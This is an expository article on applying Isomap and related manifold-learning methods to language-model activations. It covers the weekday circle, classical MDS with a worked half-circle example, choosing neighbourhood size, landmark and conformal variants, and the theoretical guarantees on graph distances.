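# Using Isomap to recover latent variables from neural network activations, and when the manifold assumption fails

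## Activations, latent variables and distance along a manifold

Isomap describes high-dimensional data with a few coordinates per point. It assumes that the points lie on or near a curved line or surface inside a much larger space, and looks for coordinates that reproduce distances measured along that line or surface. Joshua Tenenbaum and two co-authors introduced it in 2000 as a general tool for data analysis. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, have since applied the same idea to the numbers those networks compute. If a language model reads a hundred sentences that each mention a different year, its internal numbers may fall along a curve in order of date, and Isomap is one way to find that curve without knowing the dates.

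### Collecting an activation cloud

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector or activation. In GPT-2 small (2019), the list has 768 entries, so each activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space. Researchers mostly read activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

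Researchers can learn little from a single activation, so they collect many and study the cloud of points these form. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) use a typical method in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They wrote 20 sentence templates such as "On Monday, she missed her train", filled each with all seven days, and ran the 140 prompts through the open-weights model Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded the activation at the weekday token in layer 2 and averaged over the templates to get one centroid for each day.

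The cloud of activations depends on the layer, the token position and the prompts. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied weekdays in the same model, but they used questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" and activations from layer 28. They grouped the activations by correct answer, so this example belongs to the Friday group. When the model is about to answer such a question, the seven weekday names together have 0.739 of the next-token probability, compared with 0.021 at the end of the template sentences. In arithmetic prompts, activations from such a late layer probably have as much to do with the word the model is about to output as with the day it has read.

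Averaging also hides how widely the activations scatter. When Gupta and colleagues used weekday tokens from ordinary web text, the activations for any one day scattered by 0.65 of the radius of the ring on which the centroids lie, while the centroids of neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart.

### Encoding a latent variable

The weekday in these prompts is a latent variable, an underlying quantity that the activations may encode. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) make "encode" precise in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They define a feature as a metric space, a set of possible values with a distance between any two. For years of the twentieth century, the values run from 1900 to 1999 and the distance is |x − y|. For dates, the values lie on a circle and the distance is min(|x − y|, 365 − |x − y|), which puts 31 December next to 1 January.

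Under their continuous correspondence hypothesis, a map φ takes values to directions in activation space. Different values go to different directions, and a small change in value produces a small change in direction. This is a stronger condition than the information being present somewhere in the vector. If a variable has only seven separate values, φ produces seven separate points, and the hypothesis doesn't imply that a curve joins them.

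### Bending, stretching, cutting and gluing a wire

The set of activations that φ assigns to the values of the latent variable is like a thin wire. The values are marks along the wire, one every centimetre, labelled 1900, 1901 and so on up to 1999.

A short enough piece of the wire looks like a straight line, however contorted the whole wire is. A manifold is a set that looks like flat space of one fixed dimension when viewed up close near any of its points. That dimension, called the intrinsic dimension, is 1 for the wire and 2 for the surface of a ball. (A wire with two ends is, strictly, a manifold with boundary.) It does not depend on the number of dimensions in the surrounding space. Meila and Zhang (2023) use the ethanol molecule as an example in *Manifold learning*. Its nine atoms need 27 coordinates, but two groups of atoms can rotate against the rest, and 50,000 recorded configurations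 lie near a surface of intrinsic dimension 2.

The straight line between two ethanol configurations runs mostly through shapes that the molecule cannot take. A more sensible measure is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path that stays on the surface. The end marks on the wire are 99 centimetres apart when it is straight. Bending it into a half circle reduces the straight-line distance between them to about 63 centimetres, but the distance along the wire is still 99 centimetres. Marks 10 centimetres apart along the half circle are 9.96 centimetres apart in a straight line. Because the two distances nearly agree over short stretches, Isomap estimates geodesic distance by adding up many short straight steps.

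Bending the wire doesn't change distances along it. A match between two sets that preserves distances along them is called an isometry, so the match between the straight and bent wires is one. If the marks were an inch apart instead of a centimetre, every distance would grow by the same factor, and the match would be a scaled isometry. Because the units of activation space are arbitrary, a scaled isometry is the most we can hope for.

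If the wire stretches unevenly, the mark for 1934 still lies between those for 1933 and 1935, but the gaps between marks no longer measure time. The years and the points on the wire are still related by a homeomorphism, a continuous one-to-one match with a continuous inverse. A homeomorphism preserves connectedness and loops and, on a wire, the order of the marks up to reversal.

Cutting or gluing the wire destroys even the order of the years. After a cut, no path along the wire connects the two pieces, so we can't tell from the wire which piece comes first. Gluing the two ends together makes 1999 a neighbour of 1900. Gluing two points in the middle together forms a cross at the joint, so the wire is no longer a manifold.

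If the set of values is closed and bounded, the correspondence hypothesis of Modell and colleagues implies a homeomorphism, because a continuous one-to-one map on such a set always has a continuous inverse. An isometry requires a further assumption about how similarity between activations decreases with distance between values.

"Isometry" also has a second meaning. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) uses it for rotations, reflections and shifts of the whole activation space, which preserve straight-line distances. Bending a wire is not an isometry in that sense. The paper's argument also bears on where to collect activations. In the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, the model compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors by dot products. Multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose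 leaves every dot product, and so every output, the same, but it can stretch the cloud of query vectors a great deal. (Many models also encode token positions by rotating queries and keys, which restricts the permitted matrices but still allows some that change distances.) Distance along a curve of query vectors therefore depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights the model has, and isn't determined by what the model computes. The residual stream is the same for all of these sets of weights, which is a good reason to collect activations there.

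### Directions, probes and sparse autoencoders

The standard tools for studying activations are linear, and most work on curved features still begins with them.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few perpendicular directions that capture most of the spread in a cloud of points. These directions span the flat subspace of a chosen dimension that minimizes the sum of squared distances between the points and their projections. Projecting the wire onto this subspace doesn't straighten it, so marks far apart along the wire can land on the same spot.

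A linear probe is a regression or classifier that predicts a label from activations using a formula of the form w·h + b, where h is the activation and the experimenter fits w and b to labelled examples. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026), for instance, each probe is trained on 4,000 activations and tested on 1,000 new ones. The technique's main limitation, which Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*, is that the probe and the model are trained separately, so a good score shows that the activations carry the property but not whether the model uses it. He cites an experiment in which probes could learn to predict a property even though it never varied in the models' training data and so could not help with the task.

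A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of directions used. Researchers use SAEs to separate the many things that a single activation encodes.

These tools are based on the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the activation as a sum h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present in the input. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) distinguish two claims in the usual statement of the hypothesis, that every feature lies along a one-dimensional line and that activations are sparse sums of features, and reject the first. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024),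 Chris Olah accepts the distinction and argues that additivity matters far more. On this view, a representation is linear if features add when they occur together and a stronger feature has a longer vector, however many dimensions each feature occupies.

The multidimensional version of the hypothesis replaces each single direction with a small subspace. Engels and colleagues write the activation as a sum of terms Vᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ is a short list of numbers and the matrix Vᵢ places it in a subspace nearly perpendicular to all the others. A feature counts as truly multidimensional only if it can't be split into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, let each term range over a manifold, with a straight direction as a special case, so the activation can still be a sum of features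 when those features are curved.

It is also compatible with successful linear probes. A curve can bend through many dimensions while moving steadily along one of them, and a probe needs only that one. Modell and colleagues suggest that a network might bend a feature so that linear maps can compute more from it, since much of what a layer does to its input is linear. A linear map can recover the value z from a simple arc, and any polynomial in z up to degree p from a curve that winds through p + 2 dimensions in the right way.

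### The weekday loop

Days of the week became the standard example of a feature that no single direction can represent. Engels and colleagues took SAEs for GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, grouped dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways, and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. One group in each model responded to days of the week, and a PCA plot of its reconstructions showed the seven days in calendar order around a circle. A straight line cannot represent this cycle because it would put two neighbouring days at opposite ends. The circle is only a first approximation, since Modell and colleagues show that in Mistral 7B the loop also bends up and down along the third principal component.

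On such a loop, straight-line distance misstates how far apart two days are. If seven points are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.87 apart and days three steps apart are 1.95 apart, a ratio of 2.25 where the calendar has 3. Measuring around the edge gives exactly 3. Wurgaft and colleagues found a much larger gap in real activations. They fitted smooth curves through centroids in Llama-3.1-8B and compared distances between activations with distances between the model's output probabilities. For people's ages, the correlation was 0.999 measured along the curve and 0.36 measured straight across; for months, it was 0.89 and 0.53. The low straight-line correlations are more informative than the high ones along the curve, which are partly expected because the team also measured output distances along a fitted curve. Distances along two curves that pass through the same labels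 in the same order must increase together.

Curved features also have a practical appeal to researchers, because a person can look at a curve. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) places them between linear tools, which miss nonlinear structure, and methods that explain a network's activations with a second neural network, which is itself opaque. The paper notes that the geometric structures found earlier were either flat, like maps of places, or one-dimensional, like the calendar.

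### Four questions about a recovered curve

Suppose someone runs Isomap on a set of activations and the output lines up closely with calendar dates. Concluding from this that the model represents time as a curve takes four steps, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. Do the activations form a manifold? Bhalla and colleagues admit that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope". A smooth closed curve passes through any seven points, so drawing one through seven centroids proves nothing about the space between them. Gupta and colleagues argue that the weekday loop is really seven separate states.

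2. Does the graph measure distance along the manifold correctly? Isomap never sees the wire, only points scattered along it, and it joins each point to those nearby. Where two strands of the wire pass close to each other, a false link acts like a drop of solder. Modell and colleagues warn that such links cause enormous errors and that researchers often have to remove them by hand.

3. Does distance along the manifold match distance in the latent variable? The wire may have stretched. Years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small come out in nearly perfect order, for example, but with wider gaps between the recent ones.

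4. Does the model use the structure? GPT-2 arranges weekdays in a circle, yet when Engels and colleagues gave it 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", it completed 8 correctly, about what guessing would achieve. Mistral 7B, which has a similar circle, got 31. GPT-2 may still use its circle for something other than arithmetic. To find out, one has to move the activations along the circle and see whether the output changes.

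## How Isomap turns distances into coordinates

Isomap needs only a table of distances between N points, and it returns d coordinates for each point. Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000), in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, describe the standard version in three steps:

1. Join nearby points to make a neighbourhood graph.
2. Find the shortest route through the graph between every pair of points.
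3. Use classical multidimensional scaling (MDS) to place the points in a low-dimensional space, so that straight-line distances there match the lengths of the routes.

Isomap builds on older techniques. Warren Torgerson published classical MDS in 1952, and *Local Multidimensional Scaling for Nonlinear Dimension Reduction, Graph Drawing and Proximity Analysis* credits Kruskal and Seery (1980) with drawing graphs by giving it shortest-path lengths as input. Isomap's new idea was to build the graph from data points and use it to flatten a curved surface.

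### Building the graph and finding the shortest routes

Isomap commonly joins two points with an edge either if the straight-line distance between them is less than a chosen radius, or if at least one is among the k nearest neighbours of the other. Each edge's length is the straight-line distance between its two points. From here on, Isomap ignores the straight-line distances between points that aren't joined.

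Isomap can find the shortest routes using a table that initially holds the edge length for each joined pair and infinity for every other pair. The algorithm takes each point m in turn and replaces every entry d(i, j) with the smaller of d(i, j) and d(i, m) + d(m, j), the length of the shortest route through m found so far. After it has done this for all N points, the table holds the graph distances. If the graph is in several pieces, distances between the pieces are still infinite. When only a few points lie outside the main piece, Tenenbaum and colleagues recommend deleting them.

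Graph distances can be too short or too long. On a curve, each straight step cuts a corner, so the total is slightly less than the true length. On a surface, the path has to zigzag through the available points, which makes it longer. *Mapping a manifold of perceptual observations* (Tenenbaum, 1997) compared graph distances with true distances on a "Swiss roll", a flat rectangle rolled into a spiral. The two correlated at more than 0.99, but the graph distances were too long by a roughly constant factor. This does little harm because the scale of the coordinates is arbitrary. Both errors vanish as the points become denser, under conditions on shape and sampling.

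### Classical multidimensional scaling

Let D be the N × N table of graph distances. Classical MDS computes

B = −½ J D² J, where J = I − (1/N)11ᵀ.

Here D² means that each entry of D is squared (it is not a matrix product), I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of N ones. Multiplying by J on both sides subtracts the mean of each row and each column. Written out for one entry,

B(i, j) = −½ [d(i, j)² − rᵢ − rⱼ + g],

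where rᵢ is the mean of row i of the squared distances and g is the mean of the whole table.

The point of this is to turn distances into dot products, as Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Scaling, Sammon Mapping, and Isomap*, derive in detail. Suppose that the distances really do come from points y₁, …, y_N in a flat space, with their average at the origin. Then

d(i, j)² = |yᵢ|² + |yⱼ|² − 2 yᵢ·yⱼ.

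When we average over j, the dot products average to zero, so rᵢ = |yᵢ|² + s, where s is the mean squared length of the points. Averaging rᵢ over i gives g = 2s. Substituting these into the formula for B(i, j) cancels all the squared lengths, leaving B(i, j) = yᵢ·yⱼ.

The last step is to find points with these dot products. B is symmetric, so it equals a sum of terms λₚvₚvₚᵀ, where the vₚ are perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1 and the λₚ are their eigenvalues. If we give point i the coordinates √λ₁·v₁(i), √λ₂·v₂(i) and so on, the dot product of points i and j equals B(i, j). Keeping only the d largest eigenvalues gives the d-dimensional coordinates whose dot products come closest to B in total squared error. The computer finds this solution directly, with no risk of getting stuck in a worse one. The solution isn't unique, because rotating or reflecting all the points doesn't change their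 dot products, so a recovered line of years may run backwards.

The squaring of the distances is easy to miss, and the tutorial by Ghojogh and colleagues omits it from its formula for Isomap. Without it, if points are evenly spaced on a line, Isomap places two points that are four steps apart only twice as far apart as neighbours.

When D contains straight-line distances, classical MDS gives the same coordinates as principal component analysis (PCA). Isomap is therefore equivalent to PCA when its graph joins every pair of points, and any difference between the two comes from which edges the graph leaves out.

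Some tables of distances don't fit in any flat space. For example, suppose four points lie around a loop, each one unit from its neighbours and two units from the point opposite. B then has eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and −1, and the negative eigenvalue has no real square root. Classical MDS drops it and puts the points on a circle of radius 1, where opposite points are still 2 apart but neighbours are 1.41 apart instead of 1. An exact arrangement exists only if B has no negative eigenvalues, so large negative eigenvalues are a warning that the coordinates distort the distances. They can be small in practice. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies classical MDS to a measure of how separable different emotions are in a model's activations, and reports only one or two negative eigenvalues per layer, with less than 1% of the total variance in nearly every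 layer that separates emotions.

### Five points on a half circle

Suppose five points lie on a half circle of radius 1, at 0, 45, 90, 135 and 180 degrees. The straight-line distance is 2 sin 22.5° = 0.765 between neighbouring points and 1.41 between points two steps apart. If Isomap connects points within 0.8 of each other, the graph is a chain of four edges. The graph distance between the ends is 4 × 0.765 = 3.06, compared with 3.14 along the arc and 2 straight across.

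In units of 0.765², the squared graph distances from the first point are 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, with mean 6. The means of the five rows are 6, 3, 2, 3 and 6, and the overall mean is 4. So the first entry of B is −½(0 − 6 − 6 + 4) = 4, the next is −½(1 − 6 − 3 + 4) = 2, and the full first row is 4, 2, 0, −2, −4. The entry in row i and column j of B is the product of the ith and jth numbers in the list −2, −1, 0, 1, 2. B therefore has a single nonzero eigenvalue, 10 × 0.765² = 5.86, with eigenvector (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2)/√10. Multiplying the eigenvector by √5.86 gives five evenly spaced points on a line.

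| Angle | True position along the arc | Isomap coordinate | First PCA coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.57 | −1.53 | −1.00 |
| 45° | −0.79 | −0.77 | −0.71 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 135° | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 180° | 1.57 | 1.53 | 1.00 |

PCA needs two dimensions for these points because it reproduces the half circle. Its first coordinate has the points in the right order but shrinks the outer gaps to 0.29, compared with 0.71 for the inner ones. This coordinate still has a correlation of 0.99 with the angle, so a high correlation with the latent variable is weak evidence that a method has straightened the curve. The gaps between neighboring points are a better check.

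With nine points instead of five, the end-to-end graph distance rises to 3.12, and the error falls to about a quarter of what it was.

### Choosing the neighbourhood size

The same five points show what happens when the neighbourhood is the wrong size. If the radius is below 0.765, the graph has no edges. Above 1.41, the shortest path can skip points, and the end-to-end distance drops to 2.83. Above 1.85 it drops to 2.61, and above 2 the ends are joined directly and Isomap is equivalent to PCA.

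The nearest-neighbour rule can create shortcuts at the ends of a curve. With k = 2, each end point has neighbours on one side only, so it is also linked to the point at 90 degrees, two steps away. The end-to-end distance is then 2.83, even though k is as small as it can sensibly be. Keeping an edge only when each point is on the other's list of nearest neighbours removes the shortcuts and restores the chain.

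Tenenbaum and colleagues find k easier to set than a radius because it doesn't depend on the units of the data. They warn that k can give misleading results when the intrinsic dimension varies across the data. scikit-learn's *sklearn.manifold.Isomap*, a widely used Python implementation, defaults to five neighbours. *Riemannian Regression* (2026) and *Assessing the impact of dimensionality reduction on clustering performance* (2026) both raise k until the graph is connected, the first by adding one neighbour at a time and the second by starting at 5 and doubling.

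Isomap needs a connected graph, but raising k until the graph is connected will add edges across any real gaps in the data. Gupta and colleagues collected 20 activations for each day of the week. If each day's activations lie closer to one another than to those for any other day, the graph has at least seven pieces for every k up to 19. Raising k further will eventually connect them, even if the model has no states between Monday and Tuesday. Reporting the seven pieces would be more informative.

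The emotion study chooses k to maximise trustworthiness, a score that falls when points that were not neighbours in the data become neighbours in the output. This at least tests the result, but only locally, and a map can keep local neighbourhoods intact while getting the long distances wrong. I would trust a recovered curve more if it stayed much the same over a range of k.

 

### Choosing the number of dimensions

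The user also chooses d, the number of output coordinates. Tenenbaum and colleagues choose it from the residual variance,

1 − R²(D, D_Y),

where D holds the graph distances, D_Y holds the straight-line distances between the output points, and R is the ordinary correlation over all entries of the two tables. They plot this against d and look for the "elbow", where an extra dimension stops helping. For the Swiss roll the curve bottoms out at d = 2, as it should. A single eigendecomposition is enough for the whole plot, because increasing d adds a coordinate without changing the earlier ones.

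The paper measures Isomap's residual variance against graph distances and PCA's against straight-line distances. On the half circle, Isomap's residual variance is zero at d = 1, while PCA's is 0.08 at d = 1 and zero at d = 2. Isomap's residual variance can be low even when the graph distances are wrong, because it only measures how well the coordinates reproduce those distances.

### The original demonstrations

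The 1997 version of Isomap differed from the standard one in two ways. It picked a random tenth of 10,000 data points as nodes and joined two nodes if they were the two closest to some data point. It then used ordinal MDS, which tries to preserve only the rank order of the distances. In one test, Tenenbaum generated points with 50 coordinates. Ten were nonlinear functions of five hidden numbers, with a little noise, and the other forty were pure noise. Isomap's error fell sharply up to five dimensions and only gradually after that, while PCA indicated ten dimensions. In a second test, he rendered images of a head from different angles. Isomap's two coordinates had correlations of 0.99 and 0.95 with the two viewing angles. PCA gave no interpretable result on the same images.

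The standard version needs about a tenth as much data. In the 2000 paper, it used 698 face images of 64 × 64 pixels, with k = 6, and produced three coordinates. These had correlations of 0.99 with left-right pose, 0.90 with up-down pose and 0.92 with lighting direction. This is the closest precedent for recovering years from activations, because the researchers knew the hidden variables, kept them from the algorithm and compared them with its coordinates afterwards.

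The paper's test on 1,000 handwritten 2s had no such known values to check against. The team used a radius instead of k to choose neighbors because they didn't expect the dimension to be constant. They judged by eye that the first two coordinates followed the digit's bottom loop and top arch. Judging by eye gives much weaker evidence than checking against known values, but it is the only option when nobody knows in advance what variable a network encodes.

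### Computing cost and landmark points

Isomap takes a fraction of a second on the centroids of a hundred years, but running time matters when the points are individual activations. The shortest-path procedure described above takes about N³ steps, which is 10¹² for 10,000 activations. Dijkstra's algorithm, which works outward from one starting point at a time, reduces this to about kN² log N. *Road to scalability for efficient graph search on massively parallel neuromorphic hardware* (2026) notes that it is generally faster on sparse graphs like these. The eigendecomposition of the full table still takes about N³ steps.

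De Silva and Tenenbaum, in *Global Versus Local Methods in Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2002), reduce both costs with landmark Isomap. They choose n landmark points, usually at random, and compute graph distances only from these to all the others. Classical MDS places the landmarks, and each remaining point then gets its position from its distances to them, much as a satellite receiver finds its location. If δ is the list of squared distances from a point to the landmarks, and δ̄ is the average of these lists over the landmarks themselves, then coordinate p of the point is

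½ vₚ·(δ̄ − δ)/√λₚ,

with vₚ and λₚ from the landmarks' own MDS. On the half circle, with landmarks at 0, 90 and 180 degrees, this puts the 45-degree point at −0.77, exactly where full Isomap puts it.

The two stages take about knN log N and n²N steps. With 10,000 points and 100 landmarks, the second stage takes about 10⁸ steps instead of 10¹². In *FastMap, MetricMap, and Landmark MDS are all Nyström Algorithms*, Platt (2005) identifies the shortcut as a case of the Nyström approximation, a general way to estimate the eigenvectors of a large matrix from a few of its columns.

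A d-dimensional embedding needs at least d + 1 landmarks, and they must not lie close to a flat subspace of lower dimension. On a Swiss roll of 2,000 points, four random landmarks gave nearly the same result as full Isomap, but three landmarks deliberately chosen to lie almost in a line gave a skewed result.

### Conformal Isomap for uneven stretching

Plain Isomap reproduces distances along the manifold, including any uneven stretching. De Silva and Tenenbaum's second variant, conformal Isomap, tries to undo stretching that varies from place to place but is the same in every direction at each point. It divides the length of the edge between points i and j by √(M(i)M(j)), where M(i) is the mean distance from point i to its k nearest neighbours. Where the map from latent values to data has stretched the manifold, the points are further apart, so M is larger and the division shrinks the edges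 back.

This works only if the latent values were sampled uniformly. Otherwise, wide spacing could come from stretching or from sparse sampling, and the data alone aren't enough to distinguish them. In one test, de Silva and Tenenbaum spread 2,000 points evenly over a disk and projected them onto a sphere to form a "fishbowl". Conformal Isomap recovered the disk, but plain Isomap did not. When they spread the points evenly over the fishbowl instead, conformal Isomap failed too. It still worked when the sampling was moderately non-uniform, though it generally needs more data than plain Isomap because it estimates density as well as distance.

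For a one-dimensional variable such as the year, the assumption almost entirely determines the spacing of the output. If we have one centroid per year, conformal Isomap divides each gap by the typical size of the gaps around it, so the output is close to evenly spaced however the model spaces the years. It would largely erase the wider gaps between recent years in GPT-2 small, and the even spacing would not be evidence about the model. If we instead use activations from ordinary text, and recent years come up more often, their points are denser and the method will stretch the recent decades.

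### New points and the way back

Isomap returns coordinates only for the points it was given, so placing a new activation requires an extension to the method. scikit-learn links the new point to its nearest neighbours in the original data, computes its graph distances to all the original points, and projects these onto the existing eigenvectors. This amounts to using the landmark formula with every original point as a landmark. On the half circle, a new point at 67.5 degrees lands at −0.385, almost midway between its neighbours at −0.77 and 0.

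Routes to the new point should pass only through original points. Ghojogh and colleagues found this awkward to program, so they also let routes pass through other new points, which slightly shifted the new points' average position. A more serious problem for work on activations is that the extension will assign a year even to an activation from a sentence that has nothing to do with dates, because every vector has nearest neighbours. It is therefore worth checking how far the new point lies from the original points.

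Converting a coordinate back into an activation requires a separate map. *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery* (2026) had to add a reconstruction step before it could score Isomap on scrambled images. In 1997 Tenenbaum fitted a smooth interpolating network to 1,000 pairs of coordinates and face images, and used it to generate faces at coordinates that had no image. The 2000 paper's morphs between images don't need such a map because they show the existing images closest to the desired coordinates. Moving an activation along the curve from 1934 to 1950 to watch the model's output requires fitting a map first, and an unexpected output may then come from the map being inaccurate between data points instead of from the model.

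## Which shapes Isomap can recover

Isomap can fail at two stages. The graph distances may not match distances along the manifold, and MDS may then find no flat arrangement of points that fits them. Each stage has its own mathematical guarantee. Graph distances become accurate on almost any shape once the data points are dense enough. Exact coordinates are possible for far fewer shapes, and more data doesn't help with the others. They are possible for any curve with two ends, but not for a closed loop such as the days of the week.

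### When graph distance matches geodesic distance

Let d_M be the geodesic distance between two data points and d_G the graph distance. Bernstein, de Silva, Langford and Tenenbaum proved in 2000 that, under certain conditions,

(1 − λ₁) d_M ≤ d_G ≤ (1 + λ₂) d_M

for every pair of points. The tolerances λ₁ and λ₂ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the user picks in advance. Trosset and Büyükbaş (2021), in *Rehabilitating Isomap*, give a full proof for graphs that join all points within a radius ε. If we keep the two tolerances separate, the conditions are:

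- **Bending:** ε ≤ (2/π) r₀ √(24λ₁), where r₀ is the smallest radius of curvature, meaning the radius of the circle that matches the sharpest bend in any geodesic.
- **Branch separation:** ε < s₀, where s₀ is the largest distance such that any two points closer than s₀ in a straight line are at most πr₀ apart along the manifold.
- **Sampling:** every point on the manifold has a data point within geodesic distance δ, and δ < λ₂ε/4.

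The notes to the original Isomap paper give the same two limits on ε, but with a minimum density of points instead of the sampling condition.

The lower bound comes from the minimum-length lemma. Take a path of length ℓ, at most πr₀, that never bends more sharply than a circle of radius r₀. At a distance t along the path from its midpoint, the path has turned by an angle of at most t/r₀, so it still advances in the direction it had at the midpoint at a rate of at least cos(t/r₀). Integrating from −ℓ/2 to ℓ/2 shows that the two ends are at least 2r₀ sin(ℓ/(2r₀)) apart. This bound is the best possible because an arc of a circle of radius r₀ attains it exactly, as Arias-Castro and Le Gouic (2017) point out in *Unconstrained and Curvature-Constrained Shortest-Path Distances and their Approximation*.

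Because sin u ≥ u − u³/6, the straight-line distance between the ends is at least (1 − ℓ²/24r₀²)ℓ. The lemma implies that ℓ is at most π/2 times the straight-line distance, so ℓ is at most πε/2 for any edge in the graph. By the bending condition, ℓ²/24r₀² is therefore below λ₁. Each edge falls short of the true distance between its ends by a fraction of at most λ₁, and so does any route made of edges.

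For the upper bound, we cut the geodesic between two data points into pieces no longer than ε − 2δ and move each cut point to the nearest data point, which is at most δ away. Neighbouring cut points are then within ε of each other, so the graph joins them. This lengthens the route by a factor of at most ε/(ε − 2δ), which the sampling condition keeps below 1 + λ₂.

The branch separation condition is needed because the lemma fails for paths longer than πr₀. Suppose a wire is bent into a hairpin, with two straight legs of length 10 joined by a half circle of radius 1. Its tips are 2 apart in a straight line and 23.1 apart along the wire. Here r₀ is 1 and s₀ is 2. With a neighborhood radius of 2.1, the graph joins the tips directly and underestimates their distance along the wire by a factor of more than 11, however many points lie along the wire. Later work often combines r₀ and s₀ in a single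 number, the reach, which is the largest distance such that every point less than that far from the manifold has a unique closest point on it. The hairpin's reach is 1, because a point midway between the legs has two closest points, each at distance 1.

For a curve with two ends, the sampling condition is much stricter than necessary. With both tolerances at 5%, the theorem allows edges up to 0.70r₀ long and requires a data point within 0.0087r₀ of every point on the curve. A half circle would need about 180 evenly spaced points, yet five points gave an error of only 2.6% in the earlier example. The sampling condition limits zigzagging, which can't happen on a route along a curve. If the graph joins each point to the next, the only error comes from straight edges being shorter than the arcs they replace. For a step of length ℓ, the relative error is about ℓ²/(24r₀²), which is 2.6% for steps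 of 45 degrees.

### Convexity and crossings

Trosset and Büyükbaş show that graph distances can be accurate on shapes that are not convex. Many authors had concluded otherwise because Bernstein and colleagues assumed that the manifold was "geodesically convex". That term meant only that any two points are joined by a geodesic of the shortest possible length, which is true of every closed and bounded manifold in one piece.

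Their own proof doesn't fully cover a flat sheet with a hole, which is the case people argue about. Shortest paths around the hole run along its edge, so they aren't smooth geodesics. The geodesics in the rest of the sheet are straight, which makes r₀ infinite, so the proof's conditions, taken literally, would allow edges long enough to jump across the hole. Arias-Castro and Le Gouic cover this case by proving that shortest paths through the graph approach true shortest paths on any closed and bounded set where points that are close in a straight line are also close along the set. Their result requires the neighborhood radius to shrink, and the gaps between data points to shrink faster than the radius.

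This result also holds for shapes that aren't manifolds, such as a wire glued to itself at a crossing, where the shortest path may switch from one strand to the other at the joint. Accurate graph distances are therefore not evidence that activations form a manifold.

### How many points the guarantee requires

The original Isomap paper turns the sampling condition into a number of points per unit of volume. For a manifold of intrinsic dimension d and volume V, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − μ if the density is above

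log[V / (μ η_d (λ₂ε/16)^d)] / [η_d (λ₂ε/8)^d],

where η_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The formula comes from covering the manifold with small balls of radius λ₂ε/8 and requiring a data point in every one. The denominator is the volume of one ball, and the logarithm allows for the chance that at least one of the many balls is empty.

With sides of length 1, a radius of 0.5, a tolerance of 10% and a probability of 95%, the formula gives about 650 points for a curve, 110,000 for a surface and 18 million for a three-dimensional manifold. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. Isomap flattened the original Swiss roll, which is a surface, with 1,000 points. But the number of points needed does grow with dimension. In *Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning* (2020), Arias-Castro and Chau put the largest gap between n random points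 at around (log n / n)^(1/d). If we ignore the logarithm, halving the gap takes twice as many points on a curve and 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions.

Halving the error is harder still, because a larger radius reduces one source of error but increases another. If a is the largest gap and r the radius, zigzagging contributes a relative error of order a/r and corner-cutting one of order r². The total error is smallest when r is proportional to a^(1/3), which makes it of order a^(2/3). Halving it then takes about 8 times as many points on a surface and about 180 times as many in five dimensions. If the manifold is isometric to a convex region of flat space, the error improves to order a.

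Arias-Castro and Chau prove that the best possible error for any method is of order a². They achieve this error by fitting a mesh of small flat pieces through the data points and measuring paths across it, but the mesh in their proof takes far too long to compute. On a curve, the chain of edges between neighbouring points is already such a mesh, which is why going from five points to nine on the half circle cut the error to a quarter.

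The number of neighbours also has to increase with the amount of data. Davis and Sethuraman prove in *Approximating Geodesics via Random Points* (2019) that the routes, not only their lengths, converge to shortest paths in a convex region, provided the radius shrinks more slowly than (log n / n)^(1/d). The number of data points within the radius then grows without limit, which stops the zigzags from adding up. The original paper's conditions for the nearest-neighbour rule similarly tie k to the density of points. Running Isomap with scikit-learn's default of five neighbours on ever larger samples from a surface therefore falls outside these guarantees, though this matters much less on a curve.

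All of these results assume that edges are measured along straight lines in a flat surrounding space. *Inference for Dispersion and Curvature of Random Objects* (2025) described error bounds for more general spaces as an open problem. *Computing Fréchet Means on Unknown Submanifolds of Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) extends the graph-distance theorem to data inside curved spaces, under similar conditions on edges and coverage. This extension could be useful for activations scaled to length 1 and compared by angle, since these lie on a sphere.

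For activations, the theorems are more useful for explaining failures than for guaranteeing recovery. Nobody knows r₀ or s₀ for a real activation cloud, because a finite set of points doesn't determine every bend between them. The latent variable may also have a fixed number of distinct values. A million prompts that mention years of the twentieth century still cover only a hundred years, so adding more won't close the gap between the centroids for 1934 and 1935.

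### Flat, convex shapes and exact coordinates

Zha and Zhang (2007), in *Continuum Isomap for manifold learnings*, study the case where the geodesic distances are exact. They replace the table of distances with a function defined on every pair of points on the manifold, and the eigenvectors with eigenfunctions. This version of Isomap has no sampling error, so any remaining distortion comes from the method.

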